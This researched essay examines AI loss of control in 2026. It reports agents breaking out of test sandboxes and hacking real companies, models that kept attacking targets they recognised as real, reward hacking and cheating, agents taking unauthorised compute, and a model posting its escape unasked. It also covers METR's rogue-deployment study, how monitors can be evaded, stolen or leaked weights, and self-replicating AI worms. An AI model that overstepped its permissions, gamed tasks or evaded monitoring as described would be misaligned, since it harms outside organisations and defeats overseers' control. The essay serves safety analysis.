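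The August findings don't show agents with a plan of their own. The agents collected things that were useful for passing hacking tests, and OpenAI describes no aim beyond that. But they did pick up goals from one another that no person had assigned. Some agents read the messages, called the attack unethical in their reasoning and took no part, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data. Because agents with the same weights took different sides, asking what "the AI" wanted is misleading.

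Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, drew a warning from the incident that applies whatever the model's goal was. He asked what people should expect from much more powerful models if developers cannot contain one at this level. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who co-founded the AI safety organisation LawZero, described a wider trend, telling Nolan's magazine that models "often explicitly circumvent or break the rules given to them by users". Bengio takes little comfort in a model keeping to its assigned goal if it breaks the rules.

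Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, questions Hobbhahn's assumption that OpenAI had properly contained the model. Khlaaf told Booth that sandboxes are "notoriously insecure" and that an environment connected to a service for downloading software was never truly sealed. Nuclear plants, which Khlaaf used to audit, often physically disconnect their critical systems from the internet.

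The record supports Khlaaf about July. OpenAI knew by early July that agents had taken over the internal service, and it reconnected them to a rebuilt version of the same service within days. It later removed the service entirely, so a tighter seal was possible. But Hobbhahn's question remains a good one for the future. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, and the agents got out through flaws nobody had known about. The employee who spoke to Booth doubted that anyone could fix every flaw a creative AI might find. Completely sealing the environment would also limit testing, because agents that cannot install software cannot do much of the work that developers want to test.

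People can lose control of an AI that has no goals of its own. A guard dog that slips its lead and chases a burglar into a neighbour's house is doing what its owner trained it to do, but the owner has still lost control of it. Few people would call the dog free, though. If freedom means more than being outside someone's control, it seems to require a purpose of one's own.

It is hard to say which purposes those are. Requiring a purpose to have no outside source would be too strict, since people get many of theirs from their upbringing. A more workable test is whether the AI would keep pursuing the purpose after its operator had clearly withdrawn the task. Nobody ran that test in July. OpenAI shut the agents down, so we don't know whether they would have stopped if someone had told them that the exam was over.

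### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations. In August the company found a fourth case, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as severe.

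All four happened in tests that the same outside firm, Irregular, had built. Anthropic told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the internet available. The instructions set no limits on where the model could look for the flag. The models ran without the usual safeguards against hacking, as OpenAI's agents had, but unlike those agents they had no barrier to break through.

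The models reacted differently when signs appeared that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to share its name with the fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs its reasoning identified the company as real. It continued anyway, in some cases on the assumption that the company must be part of the exercise.
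- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped piece of software in a public library that programmers use. It was available for about an hour, and 15 outside systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, whose passwords the model then used to go further. Early on, its reasoning had noted that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay".
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company had nothing to do with the test.
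- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

In July Anthropic judged the first three incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. It reasoned that the models believed they were in a simulation, so they had no reason to think they were hurting anyone. In September it published a longer assessment that took much of this back. It now thought it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

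The reassessment is based mainly on an experiment in which Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the recorded run and changed the evidence in front of it. Clearer evidence that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but hardly changed its behaviour. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown individual results from the run without the earlier context, were also much more likely to interpret them as signs of a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue, which the company calls biased reasoning, and that the models had been reckless in pursuing their tasks.

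The same method made the third case look less reassuring. The internal research model usually continued the attack when Anthropic restarted it, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond the assigned task, worked with other agents or tried to evade oversight. These cases are therefore milder than OpenAI's in terms of the models' goals, but worse in terms of what the operator knew. OpenAI took about a week to discover the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic found its incidents only by going back through old records, about seven months late for the one in January. The two affected organisations that it could reach at first hadn't noticed either. Nobody at Anthropic was in a position to stop the models, although doing so would have been easy.

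"Loss of control" describes what happened better than "escape", because the models used a way out that people had left open and had told them did not exist. Anthropic wanted a test that affected nobody outside it and wrongly believed it had one. An operator that misunderstands its own test environment can lose control of even a perfectly obedient agent. These agents were not perfectly obedient in any useful sense, however, since a careful human tester would probably have stopped to ask.

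Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta's incident also stemmed from a configuration error. Willison (2026) reports that Google confirmed its Gemini model hacked three companies during a test in May.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another case, in which Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions online during a test by the British government's AI Security Institute. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so the model exceeded its permissions without breaking through any barrier, real or assumed.

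### The model that left because someone told it to

In April, months before these disclosures, Anthropic published a safety assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. It describes how an early version escaped its sandbox on instruction and gained broad internet access in the process.

Booth's short account leaves out the instruction and describes the model as having "gained unauthorized access", which makes the event sound like a breakout. The model's ability to get past a real barrier is alarming, but the event is weak evidence of lost control because the model was following instructions.

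It then posted details of its escape on several public but hard-to-find websites, apparently to demonstrate its success. This was a small act compared with the July intrusions, but in one respect it is closer to loss of control than the escape itself, because nobody had asked for it.

Anthropic did not regard the event as a full escape from containment, because the model never showed that it could reach its own weights, which it would have needed to operate independently of the company. The system that held the weights and ran the model was separate from the computer it escaped from.

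The same assessment mentions escapes that nobody had requested. During training, the model sometimes got round network restrictions to download data that would help it cheat on its task. It tried this in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. These episodes were rare, but they are better evidence about control than the requested escape because the model acted on its own initiative. In every case Anthropic observed, the model used the access only for the task.

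Anthropic was fairly confident that none of the early versions' misbehaviour served a hidden goal. But it judged that Mythos Preview probably posed a greater risk of this kind than any model it had released before, even though the new model was the best behaved. It compared the model to an expert mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a novice because the expert takes them up harder climbs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* likewise treats the model's behaviour as a control problem, although users had assigned the objectives.

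Set against the five conditions, the cases mostly meet the first and fall short of the next three:

| Condition | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's four incidents | Mythos sandbox test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts outside its permitted boundary | Yes | Yes, through an opening left by mistake | Leaving was permitted; the public posts were not |
| Runs without permission | No, but the agents ran commands on other companies' machines without permission | No, but the models used other organisations' systems without permission | No |
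| Keeps itself running | No, although agents regained access after OpenAI had shut them out | No | No; it never showed that it could reach its own weights |
| Nobody can stop it at acceptable cost | No; OpenAI stopped the agents within days of noticing | No; Anthropic could have stopped the runs but did not know about them | No |
| Pursues ends that nobody gave it | Disputed; some agents took up goals from other agents | Anthropic found none | No hidden goal, but nobody had asked for the posts |

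## When the model itself leaves the lab: leak, theft and open release

In July OpenAI could stop its agents because the models behind them ran on its own machines. It could not have done so if a copy of the weights had been running on someone else's. A copy can get there in four ways: people with authorized access can leak the weights, outsiders can steal them, the developer can publish them, or the model can copy itself out. In all four cases the developer can no longer decide who runs the model. Whether the AI also gains anything depends first on whether the copy has a machine to run on.

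### What a copied file needs

If each parameter, one of the individual numbers that make up a model's weights, takes up one byte, a model with one trillion parameters is a 1 terabyte (TB) file. Someone could download it in a little over two hours over a connection of one gigabit per second.

Running it is harder. To answer at a useful speed, the model needs its whole file in the memory of the chips that do the computing. Many accelerators, the GPUs and similar chips built for AI, have 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory. The new owner therefore needs at least 13 of them to hold a 1,000 GB file, and more to handle long tasks or many users.

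Chen's *Chinese unicorn Moonshot launches AI model Kimi K2 in red-hot open-source market* describes a model of this size, with a trillion parameters, that anyone can download. The model uses only 32 billion parameters at each step, but the selection changes each time, so the rest must be readily accessible.

The model can run on fewer chips. Storing each parameter in half a byte would reduce the file to 500 GB and the number of accelerators to seven, with some loss of quality. Nvidia's newer B300 chips have 288 GB each, so four of them could hold the original file. An owner willing to wait much longer for each word could also keep most of the file in ordinary memory or on disk. Turning a copied file into a running AI therefore takes mostly money and skill, and the price is falling.

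### Leaks and thefts

The best-known leak, and one of the oldest, was of LLaMA, a Meta language model with up to 65 billion parameters. Meta let approved researchers download it in February 2023, and within days the full model was on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. According to Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (2023), this was the first time a major technology company's proprietary model had leaked to the public. LLaMA needed much less hardware than today's largest models do. At two bytes per parameter, the largest version took up 130 GB, which two 80 GB accelerators could hold.

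Meta lost control of who used LLaMA, and everyone who downloaded it gained control of a copy. The model itself became no freer, because it did nothing until someone ran it, and then it responded to that person's prompts. In a letter from the US Senate (2023), Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley complained to Meta that the model was now available to anyone "without monitoring or oversight". They also mentioned Alpaca, a chatbot that Stanford researchers had built from LLaMA and took down shortly after its release because it gave false and troubling answers. Meta could not withdraw LLaMA in the same way because other people already had copies.

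The senators doubted that "leak" was the right word, arguing that Meta had handed out the file so freely that it should have known the model would spread. The practical result was much the same as publication, and Meta has since published the weights of later Llama models on purpose.

Thieves usually have reasons to keep what they take to themselves, and they don't have to break into the developer to take it. Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 business customers, discovered an intrusion in October 2026 by a criminal group that was after money, according to Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026). Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that the breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited number of accounts. Those customers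 may have lost sole control of a model without anyone touching their own systems. Later that month intruders reached Fireworks' development machines and ran their own program on them, so thieves can evidently get at computing power as well as files.

A thief who runs stolen weights becomes the model's operator. The thief may remove the model's safety training so that it stops refusing requests. This makes the model more obedient, though people sometimes describe the result as an AI set free.

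Outsiders can also steal the use of a model without taking its file. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reached Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's access, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. Anthropic still ran the model, so it could cut the group off. Rivals can also copy many of a model's abilities by training a new model on its answers, which is known as distillation. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that American agencies accuse six Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale.

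The chance that the strongest models will be stolen depends on who tries. Researchers at RAND identified 38 ways to steal a developer's model weights and defined five levels of security. A developer at level 1 can keep out amateurs, one at level 3 can resist crime syndicates or disloyal staff, and one at level 5 can withstand a state that has made it a priority target. Current best practice at the leading developers falls short of level 5, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, guessed that most of these developers were around levels 2 and 3. If that is still roughly right, a determined state could probably steal the weights of a leading closed model, and the public might not find out.

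### When the model copies itself

Self-exfiltration is closest to what people picture when they hear that an AI has escaped. The agent would have to reach the weights, which the developer may keep on a separate system, as Anthropic did in its Mythos test. It would then have to send about a terabyte to a machine that would accept it, without being stopped by anyone watching the outgoing traffic. Models have attempted something like this in staged tests, as Nolan reports, but nobody has publicly confirmed a case of a model taking its real weights out of a developer's systems.

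Copying itself successfully would not necessarily make the AI freer. If the file ended up unused on a company's server, the company's administrators would control that copy as soon as they noticed it. If a criminal had told the model to copy itself, the event would be a theft carried out by the stolen model, and the criminal would gain control.

The troubling case is a copy that starts running with nobody directing it. In a leak or theft, the developer loses control to other people, but here control might pass to no one. Even then, the AI might stay independent only until somebody noticed the electricity it was using and shut it down, unless it could also keep itself running.

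### Kimi K3, which nobody can recall

Deliberate publication is the hardest case for a definition, because the developer cannot recall the model afterwards, even though nothing has gone wrong. In July 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, the successor to its Kimi K2. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, most of them stored at half a byte each. The file is 1.56 TB, according to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, so it would just fit in the memory of twenty 80 GB accelerators.

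Kimi K3's abilities were close to those of the best closed models of that month. Moonshot AI's page accompanying the download, *Kimi K3*, reports a score of 88.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in OpenAI's July test, scored 88.8. Anyone with the hardware can therefore run a model about as good at command-line work as one that OpenAI had failed to contain a few weeks earlier.

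Nobody can get the copies back. By 27 July, when Willison wrote, seven providers were already selling access to K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, most of them at Moonshot's price. The licence still requires a company that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million in a year to make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. That may influence a company with lawyers and a reputation, but it does nothing to control private copies.

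Yet each of these copies has an operator while it runs. A hosting company can stop a customer's agent or take K3 off its machines, and the person with the basement can shut their copy down. Moonshot gave up control over the model, but thousands of people could each control a copy.

The 2026 Safety Report's wording handles this well, because somebody controls an ordinary copy of K3 and so it does not count. The EU wording is more awkward. If the "humans" in it are the developer, it would count Moonshot as having lost control as soon as strangers began downloading K3, along with the developers behind thousands of other routine releases of model weights. It is more sensible to ask whether the people running a copy can still direct and stop it.

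K3 shows the difference between a technology that cannot be recalled and an agent that cannot be stopped. Nobody can recall the design of the Kalashnikov rifle, but each rifle stops firing when the person holding it lets go of the trigger. Recalling a model would mean finding every copy, including those sitting unused on disks, while stopping an agent only requires interrupting one running process. Conversely, an agent whose weights existed in only two places could be very hard to stop if it had taken over machines that people depend on.

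The comparison with rifles is imperfect because an agent can keep acting after its owner stops paying attention. An operator who has an off switch may therefore not use it in time, as the events of July showed.

### The safeguard that publication removes

Even if all this is true, there is still a good argument that publishing the weights is already a loss of control. A developer that hosts its model provides a second line of defence behind every customer who uses it. Publishing the weights removes that defence against every failure discovered later.

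*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it hosted, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done so with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published later that year and which people download more than three million times a month. Websites that host model weights can delete them, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* regards as a significant barrier to casual misuse, but this does not remove the copies people already have.

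Being able to monitor a model matters at least as much as being able to withdraw it. Anthropic found its four incidents by searching the records of its own tests, some of them months old. No one has records of everything K3's users have done with it, so similar incidents could have happened that no one is able to look for. When Anthropic concluded that one of its models tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let it continue, it could at least try to train that tendency out of the next version and retire the old one. But users of an open model may never install a corrected version.

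A rough calculation shows how much a second line of defence can help. Suppose that 1,000 organisations run agents on the same model, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of seriously losing control of one. If their failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in a year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the developer hosts the model and catches nine out of ten such failures in time, the chance falls to 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10%. These figures are invented, and nine out of ten may be too optimistic, given how late developers noticed their own agents' break-ins. Real failures would also not be independent. Copies of one model share its flaws, so many operators could lose control at once.

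Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) are less worried. Their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* leaves loss of control out of its list of risks that open release makes worse. They see "no substantial evidence" that it belongs there, and promise to add it if evidence appears. The framework is a joint project of Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, which itself publishes open-weight models. They are probably right about the evidence, but they also write that the spread and use of open models are difficult to track, and evidence is bound to be scarce when few people can collect it. Elsewhere they warn that customers who retrain a model for their own purposes can unintentionally damage its safety training, which seems a plausible way for an operator to end up with an agent it cannot direct.

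So publishing a model's weights permanently removes a safeguard against losing control of agents, though it is not itself such a loss. The developer is somewhat like a carmaker that gives up the right to issue recalls. Every car still has brakes, and most drivers will be fine, but a fault in the brakes would be much more serious.

### Does one open model make control futile?

In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, the security expert Bruce Schneier goes much further, arguing that nothing about the July attack depended on OpenAI's models in particular. A smaller, cheaper model can match a leading one if the software around it is good enough, and the Czech company Aisle used such a model to reproduce Mythos's results in finding security flaws. K3 is free and open, so in his view it cannot have guardrails, and any American lead is a few months at most. He concludes that limiting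 who may use a model, export controls, mandatory kill switches and pauses in research are all "futile". Most such measures stop at national borders, and most don't affect a model that someone runs on their own machines. He would rather make sure that defenders have the best AI available.

His best evidence comes from Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that when its security team began to analyse the intrusion, the closed commercial models it tried first blocked its requests, because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI. It ran the model on the company's own machines, which also avoided sending the stolen passwords in the evidence outside the company.

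The argument also matters beyond hacking, because most ideas about AI policy and safety "rest on control", as Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark (2026) observes in *Import AI 465*. But Schneier treats several kinds of control as one. Limits on who may use a model are meant to stop people from attacking others with it, and they do lose much of their force when anyone can download an equally capable model. A kill switch can instead let an operator stop its own agents. OpenAI wanted its agents to stop in July, and the prospect of strangers soon running K3 did not make that any harder. Someone who runs K3 at home also needs a reliable switch to stop their own agents.

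Having the model file does not give someone the hardware to run it. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled K3, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. If the developer could run short of chips, an attacker can too. Many users will have to rent machines from companies that can watch for abuse and close accounts. For this reason, Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open models to be concentrated among well-resourced groups. The hardware limit is real but temporary, and Schneier's point about small models with good software weakens it further.

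Schneier also overstates the case on guardrails. Users can remove filters and undo safety training, but they cannot easily restore knowledge that a model never acquired. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which developers removed material on dangerous biology from the training data, and the resulting models knew much less about it, although a similar attempt with gpt-oss did not work. They accept that enough retraining can undo any safeguard, and aim only to make that retraining laborious. This approach is least promising for hacking, because the knowledge needed to attack a system is so close to the knowledge needed to defend it. Schneier was writing about hacking, so he may be nearly right on that subject.

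His conclusion about policy is more doubtful. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, mocks people who reason that the "genie is out of the bottle, so release the bigger genie". K3 cannot be recalled, but that has no bearing on whether the next, more capable model should be released. Developers decide that separately for each model, and only a decision to keep a model closed can be reversed later. OpenAI was able to lock away the weights of its research model in July because it had never published them.

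## AI that runs without permission and keeps itself running

Moonshot can never recall the weights of Kimi K3, but anyone running a copy can switch that copy off. Conversely, a developer can keep a model's weights secure on its own machines and still have agents running there that no employee knows about. This is a rogue deployment in METR's sense, because the agents run without human knowledge or permission.

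Suppose an employee asks an agent to run a long experiment and lets it use the employee's own access to the company's cloud. The agent also starts a few more agents that nobody asked for. These can use the model that the company already runs for its staff, so they don't need access to its weights. According to *Landmark new METR report* (2026), an explainer from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that covers AI risk, Anthropic and OpenAI require two people to approve any access to the weights. That makes exfiltration harder but doesn't stop agents that only use up computing time. An AI that needs computing power might also do better to stay inside an AI company, because few other places have as much of it.

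OpenAI's agents in July do not quite fit METR's definition, because OpenAI had started them and knew they were running, though it did not know what they were doing.

### Inside four companies

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR ran a pilot study of whether AI agents could start a rogue deployment inside the companies that build them, and how long it might last. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one, which included non-public information only where the companies approved it.

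METR assessed whole companies, whereas most safety tests examine one model shortly before its release. It did so because a model that is harmless in a well-guarded company might do harm in a careless one. It sorted the evidence into means (what harmful things agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the safeguards).

According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents that faced hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task, or to look as if they had. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power. After METR made one programming task hard enough, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts.

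The case that 80,000 Hours considers most relevant involved the same model. It was instructed to solve a problem with the help of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, but the account provided was out of credit. The model noted that the grader checked only the answers, so it searched online for a free AI service and used that. Agents usually work under a limit on computing power, and training rewards them for finishing tasks. An agent that could secretly get more computing power would finish more often.

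This is reward hacking again, and it requires no wish for freedom. A model that takes extra computing power to pass an assigned test is still pursuing a goal someone else set, though by unwanted means. 80,000 Hours nevertheless describes the models as able to start rogue deployments "in pursuit of their own independent goals", which is stronger than the evidence it presents. It also leaves out METR's "plausibly", even though METR had only inferred that such deployments were possible and had not caught one.

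The evidence on opportunity was mixed. The best models still had to reason in words to do hard tasks, so people could learn a lot by reading that reasoning. Companies' monitoring systems had caught many real cases of bad behaviour, but their quality varied. David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile model and got past the existing monitors with modest effort. But METR concluded that the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they could have read his notes, as they can read a model's reasoning. Rein estimated that Anthropic would catch a real model within days, or weeks at most.

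The agents were weakest in their means to do anything lasting. When progress was easy to check, they could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, but they were much worse at strategy, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do. Rein drew up 32 strategies for subverting Anthropic's monitoring, half of which would work. Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at telling which would work.

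METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a minimal rogue deployment at any of the four companies. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

Starting a rogue agent is much easier than keeping it running undetected, because each action is another chance to be noticed. Suppose a company's monitors have a 2% chance of noticing each action, independently of the others. The agent then has an 82% chance of getting through ten actions unseen (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82), a 13% chance of getting through 100, and about a 0.2% chance of getting through 300. Starting one extra agent may take ten actions, but running a hidden group for a month takes far more, since it requires backups and a consistent explanation for every bill and log entry.

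The 2% is invented, and the calculation depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If an agent found a place that the monitors did not cover, it could do hundreds of things there at no extra risk. So it is more important for a company's monitors to cover every machine than to be very good at spotting trouble on most of them.

### What the assessment leaves open

METR acknowledges that any company could have left the study without the public knowing, up to the point when it approved the use of its non-public information. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a fifth company joined and then left. If one did, it may well have had more to hide than the four that stayed, so the results could make the industry look better than it is.

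The companies could not veto the public report, which METR regards as a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. They could still remove or anonymise facts about themselves, and METR flagged this only where it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions. Because METR depends on good relations with the companies, it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. These limits don't make the main finding wrong, but the report doesn't show which company is most at risk.

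The finding is also dated. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. Most of the newer evidence comes from one company, Anthropic. In August it raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as a security blogger notes in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues from the premise that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm unnoticed. The first limitation it lists is that the models may be better at this than Anthropic believes.

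METR reviewed this part of Anthropic's report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do worse. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They thought Anthropic's evidence fell well short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and they doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

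If the models' limits are the main protection, someone has to recheck those limits each time the models improve. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in November that abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. Their result doesn't show that a robust rogue deployment is now possible, because research ability differs from stealth, at which the agents did so badly in the spring. But it makes the spring result a poor guide to the models of December.

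Outsiders now see more than they did, but they cannot always share what they learn. The October reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto their review, though it removed nothing. That month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving access similar to employees'.

In November METR published two documents based on a much closer look. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the danger that AI will speed up AI research too fast for people to manage. In it, METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The companion *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)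 discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster. The public therefore has a better-informed judgement than it had in the spring, but must take more of it on trust.

### What an AI needs in order to last

A hidden group of agents on a company's machines runs only until the company finds it. To survive discovery, an AI would need to be capable of autonomous replication, which means spreading to new machines without human help. METR introduced the phrase "autonomous replication and adaptation" in 2023, according to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference work on AI risk.

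The following year METR published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, which describes how agents that nobody controls might multiply, acquire resources and cause harm. PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources* reports that METR thought authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down stealthy clusters of such agents. It also reports that METR still gave low priority to setting a specific test threshold for this threat, and chose to concentrate on measuring how well models adapt and work independently in general. That choice makes sense if replication would require the same general abilities as many other tasks.

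In 2025 the British government's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests that splits replication into obtaining resources, obtaining the model's weights, copying them onto new machines and persisting there. The best models that spring could do many of the separate steps, but they struggled to pass service providers' identity checks and to set up copies that lasted.

Computing power remains a serious obstacle for the most capable models. A trillion-parameter model needs several accelerators, and almost all owners of such equipment would notice someone else using it. A model with 27 billion parameters, at one byte each, takes up 27 GB and fits on a single accelerator. So the AI that would be best at keeping itself running is also the hardest to find hardware for, although this is becoming less true as small models improve.

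Computing power normally has to be bought, and in the spring agents were bad at making money. METR's report describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, four days of internet access and instructions to make as much money as possible. It made no money in four runs. Newer models may do better, and an AI that steals computing power doesn't need to earn money to pay for it.

The ability of AI models to copy themselves has changed most. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that current open-weight models can break into a simple target machine and start a working copy of themselves on it. Qwen3.6-27B, a Chinese open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, spread across four virtual machines on three continents. The leading closed models succeeded considerably more often on the same targets.

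### A self-spreading program in a sealed network

The most thorough test so far of whether an AI can keep itself running used a program built at the University of Toronto. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes the program as a new kind of worm, malicious software that copies itself from one machine to the next. An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so people can stop it by repairing the flaws those attacks use. The Toronto program instead used a small open-weight language model to work out a different approach for each machine it encountered.

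The researchers released it 15 times, for a week each time, in an isolated virtual network of 33 machines. They had given the machines weaknesses common in real company networks but told the program nothing about them in advance. On average it correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, gained high-level access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them. In some runs it reached a seventh generation, a copy of a copy six times over. That amounts to taking over 70% of the machines and copying itself to 62%. (The paper gives the first figure as 73.8%, which matches the share of the identified weaknesses, not of the machines.)

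The program also ran its model on the machines it had taken over, so no AI company could cut it off, and each new copy cost nothing. Because several machines could do the reasoning for the others, removing any one of them would not have stopped the rest.

It also exploited three flaws disclosed after its model's training had ended, by reading the published warnings. Organisations often take months to install fixes, so an attacker that can act within days of a warning could attack many of them before they do.

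Guan and colleagues conclude that self-sustaining threats of this kind are "no longer theoretical". That is fair if it means that every part of the process works together in a laboratory, but it is less clear how long such a program would survive outside one. The researchers chose not to make their program stealthy, built in features to contain it, and measured how far it spread, not how well it would withstand a determined clean-up. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats the result as stronger evidence that AI can adapt on its own than that it can operate covertly. It also notes that familiar defences, such as repairing flaws, cancelling stolen passwords and dividing networks into separate parts, still block the program's spread.

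The Toronto program kept itself running, but it was never a rogue deployment, because its makers had launched it on purpose, knew where it was and could stop it. METR's hypothetical agents would run without anyone's permission but could not keep going once people started looking for them.

Permission can also lapse after an AI is launched. A criminal who released such a program without an off switch would be its operator at first, but not once it had spread beyond reach. The program might keep running even after the police arrested the criminal. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* distinguishes this kind of deliberate launch from an AI replicating on its own initiative. Agents have attempted the latter in controlled tests, but there is now much stronger evidence that they can copy themselves than that they would do so unprompted.

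### Growth against removal

Whether a population of copies survives depends on how fast it grows and how fast people remove it. Suppose that the copies increase by 50% each week, and that defenders then remove a share d of them. Each week multiplies their number by:

1.5 × (1 − d)

The number of copies holds steady when this factor equals 1, which happens when defenders remove a third of them each week (d = 1/3). If they remove 20% a week, the factor is 1.2, and after ten weeks there are about six times as many copies as at the start. If they remove 40%, the factor is 0.9, and about a third are left after ten weeks. The AI is the same in both cases, and only the defenders' effort or skill differs.

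More generally, if copies multiply by g each week, defenders have to remove more than 1 − 1/g of them each week to shrink the population. If the copies double, that means more than half. In Toronto, one starting machine led to about 20 more within a week, and at that rate defenders would have to remove about 95% a week. No population could grow that fast for long, and this one was already running out of machines. But the calculation shows why it helps to act early, before the fast phase is over, and to repair machines in advance, which lowers g.

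The formula assumes that every copy is equally easy to find, which is unlikely to be true. Suppose 900 copies run on well-managed networks and 100 run on machines that nobody inspects. Both groups grow by 50% a week, and copies stay within their group. Defenders remove 60% of the first group every week and none of the second.

At first, defenders remove 54% of all copies, well above the one third that the simple formula requires. The total falls to about 530 after three weeks, and officials might announce that they are winning, but in the fourth week it rises to about 620. After ten weeks, only about five copies remain on the well-managed networks, while nearly 5,800 are on the neglected machines. Defenders would discover their mistake late if they watched only the total, and might never discover it if they watched only their own networks.

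Whether an AI can keep itself running therefore depends on its environment as well as on the AI. The same program might die out within days in a country with well-maintained computers and keep running indefinitely in one without them. A test such as RepliBench can measure how well a model copies itself, which mostly affects g, but it cannot measure d, which depends on how people respond. METR's study of the four companies came closer to measuring d, since it examined whether a rogue deployment could withstand specific levels of effort by the company to stop it. Nobody has done the equivalent for the internet as a whole, where no single organisation has access to all the machines or the authority to clean them.

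### Would a survivor matter?

A sceptic can accept all of this and still doubt that it counts as losing control of AI. Computer worms have circulated for decades, and people have never fully removed some of them, yet governments, hospitals and banks still run their own affairs. A small language model spread across a few thousand neglected machines would be a problem for their owners, but humanity would not have lost control of anything it needs.

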